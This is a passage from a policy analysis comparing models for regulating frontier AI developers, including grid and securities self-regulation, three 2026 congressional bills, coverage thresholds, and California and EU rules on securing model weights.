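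FINRA has faced a similar challenge in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary, and the court didn't find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

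These cases suggest that an AI statute would probably be safest if it combined the SEC's power to rewrite rules with the grid's delay before a penalty takes effect. The grid's penalty process looks safer than FINRA's expulsions because a NERC penalty isn't final until FERC has had a chance to review it. But FERC can't edit a standard, and the Fifth Circuit objected to the same limit on the FTC in the first horse-racing law. FERC's review is much broader than the FTC's was, though, since FERC judges whether a standard is in the public interest.

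### Does supervision remove the speed?

An essay from the Cato Institute argues that meeting the legal requirements for a private regulator defeats the purpose of having one. People want a private regulator because it can keep up with the technology, but courts accept one only if the government supervises it closely. That supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private body was supposed to avoid.

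The essay's main evidence is the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s an SEC chairman compared the agency's power over the stock exchanges to a shotgun kept behind the door. By 1975, after failures of self-regulation, Congress had given the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. The essay concedes that some of this increase was justified.

Removing federal supervision wouldn't have made the grid's standards process fast. The four grid changes compared earlier took 238 months in total, and FERC's approval accounted for 41 of them, or 17 percent. Most of the time went into writing the standards and letting companies prepare. Supervision can also lengthen the writing when an agency orders revisions, but the card council, which had no federal supervisor, still took 88 months to bring version 4.0 fully into force.

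Finance has a quicker route for minor changes. According to Thomas, small FINRA rules take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas's April design would have used this route to update AI tests. In July, however, Thomas wrote that no rule of a private body may take effect without government approval, which is hard to reconcile with the April design. The agency could resolve this by approving a goal and limits within which technical staff may update the details. For example, it might approve a cap on how fast data can leave a secure network and let staff lower the cap whenever attackers improve. Any change outside those limits could require an official's approval.

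Cato's argument is stronger when applied to expulsion. If a developer needs the body's approval to sell its models, losing that approval could cost it billions of dollars, and a careful review of the decision will take time. But few cases should end in expulsion, and the review needn't delay routine changes to the rules.

The essay instead proposes several small private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would supervise one for hacking risks, and the health department would supervise one for biological risks. CAISI would set a common minimum standard and decide which models the system covers. The private bodies would develop and run tests, but an agency would have to make, or first review, any decision to fine a developer or block a model.

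Thomas hasn't answered that essay directly, but in April criticized a similar plan for competing private regulators. Each regulator would need enough member companies for them to hold one another to account, and a rule that guaranteed this would turn it into something like a self-regulatory organization anyway. The card system is another reason for caution, because competing scanning companies passed a badly flawed shop. The essay acknowledges the risk that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, and relies on the common minimum to contain it. For model weights, one body under CISA would make more sense than several, because a thief could use the same weights for both hacking and biology.

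A private body also has an advantage in hiring. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and argues that Congress could in theory let a federal agency pay that much but in practice never does. If inspectors are to find weaknesses in a frontier developer's network, being able to pay such salaries may matter more than finishing each rule a few months sooner.

### How far the grid comparison holds

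Utilities had a physical reason to want their neighbors regulated, because a failure on one company's lines could black out another within minutes. A theft from one AI developer doesn't disrupt its rivals' operations in this way. Rivals might suffer if the thief became a competitor or if the public lost confidence in the whole industry, but they might also win the victim's customers. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each will want its competitors inspected. That could work, but a company that wants its rivals inspected may still vote for rules it can easily meet.

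AI developers would also find it harder than utilities to pay for security, because they have no regulated rates through which to recover the cost and their customers can leave more easily. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in sales and $400 million in yearly security costs would have to raise its prices by 2 percent to recover that cost, if it lost no customers. A law would help by putting similar costs on its American competitors, but some customers could switch to a foreign model or one with freely available weights. Thomas's charge on computing providers would pay for the regulator, not for the developers' own security.

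The voting system would need the biggest changes. NERC weights the votes of hundreds of companies, but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. If six companies voted and a rule needed two-thirds, three could block it. They might block it because it was a bad rule, or because it would cost them more than it would cost the other three. A small membership would make supervision easier, since an agency can watch a dozen companies much more closely than FINRA can watch more than 3,000 brokerages.

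The politics look more like the NERC case, where legislation had been ready for years when the 2003 blackout persuaded Congress to pass it. Bills have also followed the AI incidents of summer 2026, but those incidents drew attention to how models behave rather than to the security of their weights. Congress would be able to act faster after a major theft of weights if somebody had already drafted workable rules for preventing one.

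### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None appears to give an industry body the role that NERC has for the grid.

| Bill | Main source of safety rules | Who checks the models | Power over releases |
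|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Each developer's own framework | Independent verification organizations | Emergency orders |
| MONITOR | The new Commerce regulator | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block a release |

The FRONTIER bill comes closest to making industry-written security rules binding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains, the July version required large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covered cybersecurity for model weights. The framework had to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches and meet minimum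 requirements from the Commerce Department. An independent auditor would check compliance every year.

Suppose a consortium with no legal power had adopted a rule that no more than 50 people could access a leading model's weights. If the rule had become widely accepted, a large developer would have had to take it into account in its framework, and could then have faced a fine for breaking its own commitment. But if Meta and xAI had rejected the limit, they could have argued that it was not "widely-accepted" because the industry had no common approach.

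The July bill set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, close to the cap for the grid. One continuing violation would bring at most $365 million in fines a year, less than the $400 million the hypothetical developer would spend on compliance. Fines for several violations at once could exceed that amount. The bill also required developers to report any theft of weights to the government, so hiding a theft would have been a separate violation.

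Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three and say it has no binding federal safety standards. A developer's promises might still bind that developer, but the government would have less power to strengthen weak ones.

SAFE AI, the draft bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on December 2, would instead require models to meet standards set by the government. Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." A consortium could suggest its 50-person limit to Commerce, which could adopt, change or ignore it. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so if it became law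 in July 2027, developers might not have to comply until January 2029.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Thomas reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 temporarily, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Under a statute, developers would at least know what they had to do. But requiring a license to release a model doesn't by itself protect the weights, which a thief may want long before the release.

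Many advocates of AI safety would welcome government-written standards. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they couldn't be trusted to set their own safety rules. Experience with the electric grid offers some support for a middle position, in which industry drafts the standards and a regulator can order changes. FERC's orders improved rules that the industry had drafted too weakly, and NERC's engineers knew things that FERC did not.

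The next Congress will decide whether a statute binds frontier developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats from January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for them. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because they want their own committees to handle the subject.

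### Who counts as a frontier developer

Any of these laws needs a definition of the companies it covers, and most start with how much computing a developer used to train its model. Thomas would cover anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The July version of FRONTIER used nearly the same number and added tests based on money:

| Group in the July FRONTIER bill | Training | Revenue | AI development spending |
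|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill measured the money over the previous 36 months. It counted affiliated companies together, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by dividing itself on paper, as some power companies did with their control centers. It also counted later modifications of a model toward the total for training.

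The revenue test leaves a different gap. A startup could raise $3 billion, spend it all on training a powerful model and sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the bill wouldn't require it to write a security framework, even though its weights, if stolen, might be as dangerous as Google's. A test based on what the model can do would be better for protecting weights than one based on sales. Thomas also wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with a capability test, and would leave that decision to the supervising agency because existing members would benefit from drawing the boundary to suit themselves.

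### State laws, opt-in certification and the European code

California already has a weaker version of FRONTIER's approach in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights and how it uses industry best practices. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the hypothetical developer's $400 million in security costs. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws.

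California may now add government-written rules. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the state's recommendations of November 18, 2026 call for state-set baseline standards. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

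Another California proposal, SB 813, would make certification voluntary. A state commission would license private verification organizations, and a developer they approved would get some protection from lawsuits. Nevada gives similar protection to businesses that comply with PCI DSS. SB 813 would be a weak incentive to secure model weights, because victims of a theft would struggle to win a lawsuit even against an uncertified developer.

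The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, but leaves them some choice about how to do so. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025 with comments from industry and others. One that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

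Under the code, a developer must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. This minimum is roughly RAND's SL3. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in sales, the maximum is $600 million, more than it spends on security in a year. Congress could use the same structure by passing a short law that requires developers to protect model weights and lets Commerce accept a consortium's standard as one way to comply.
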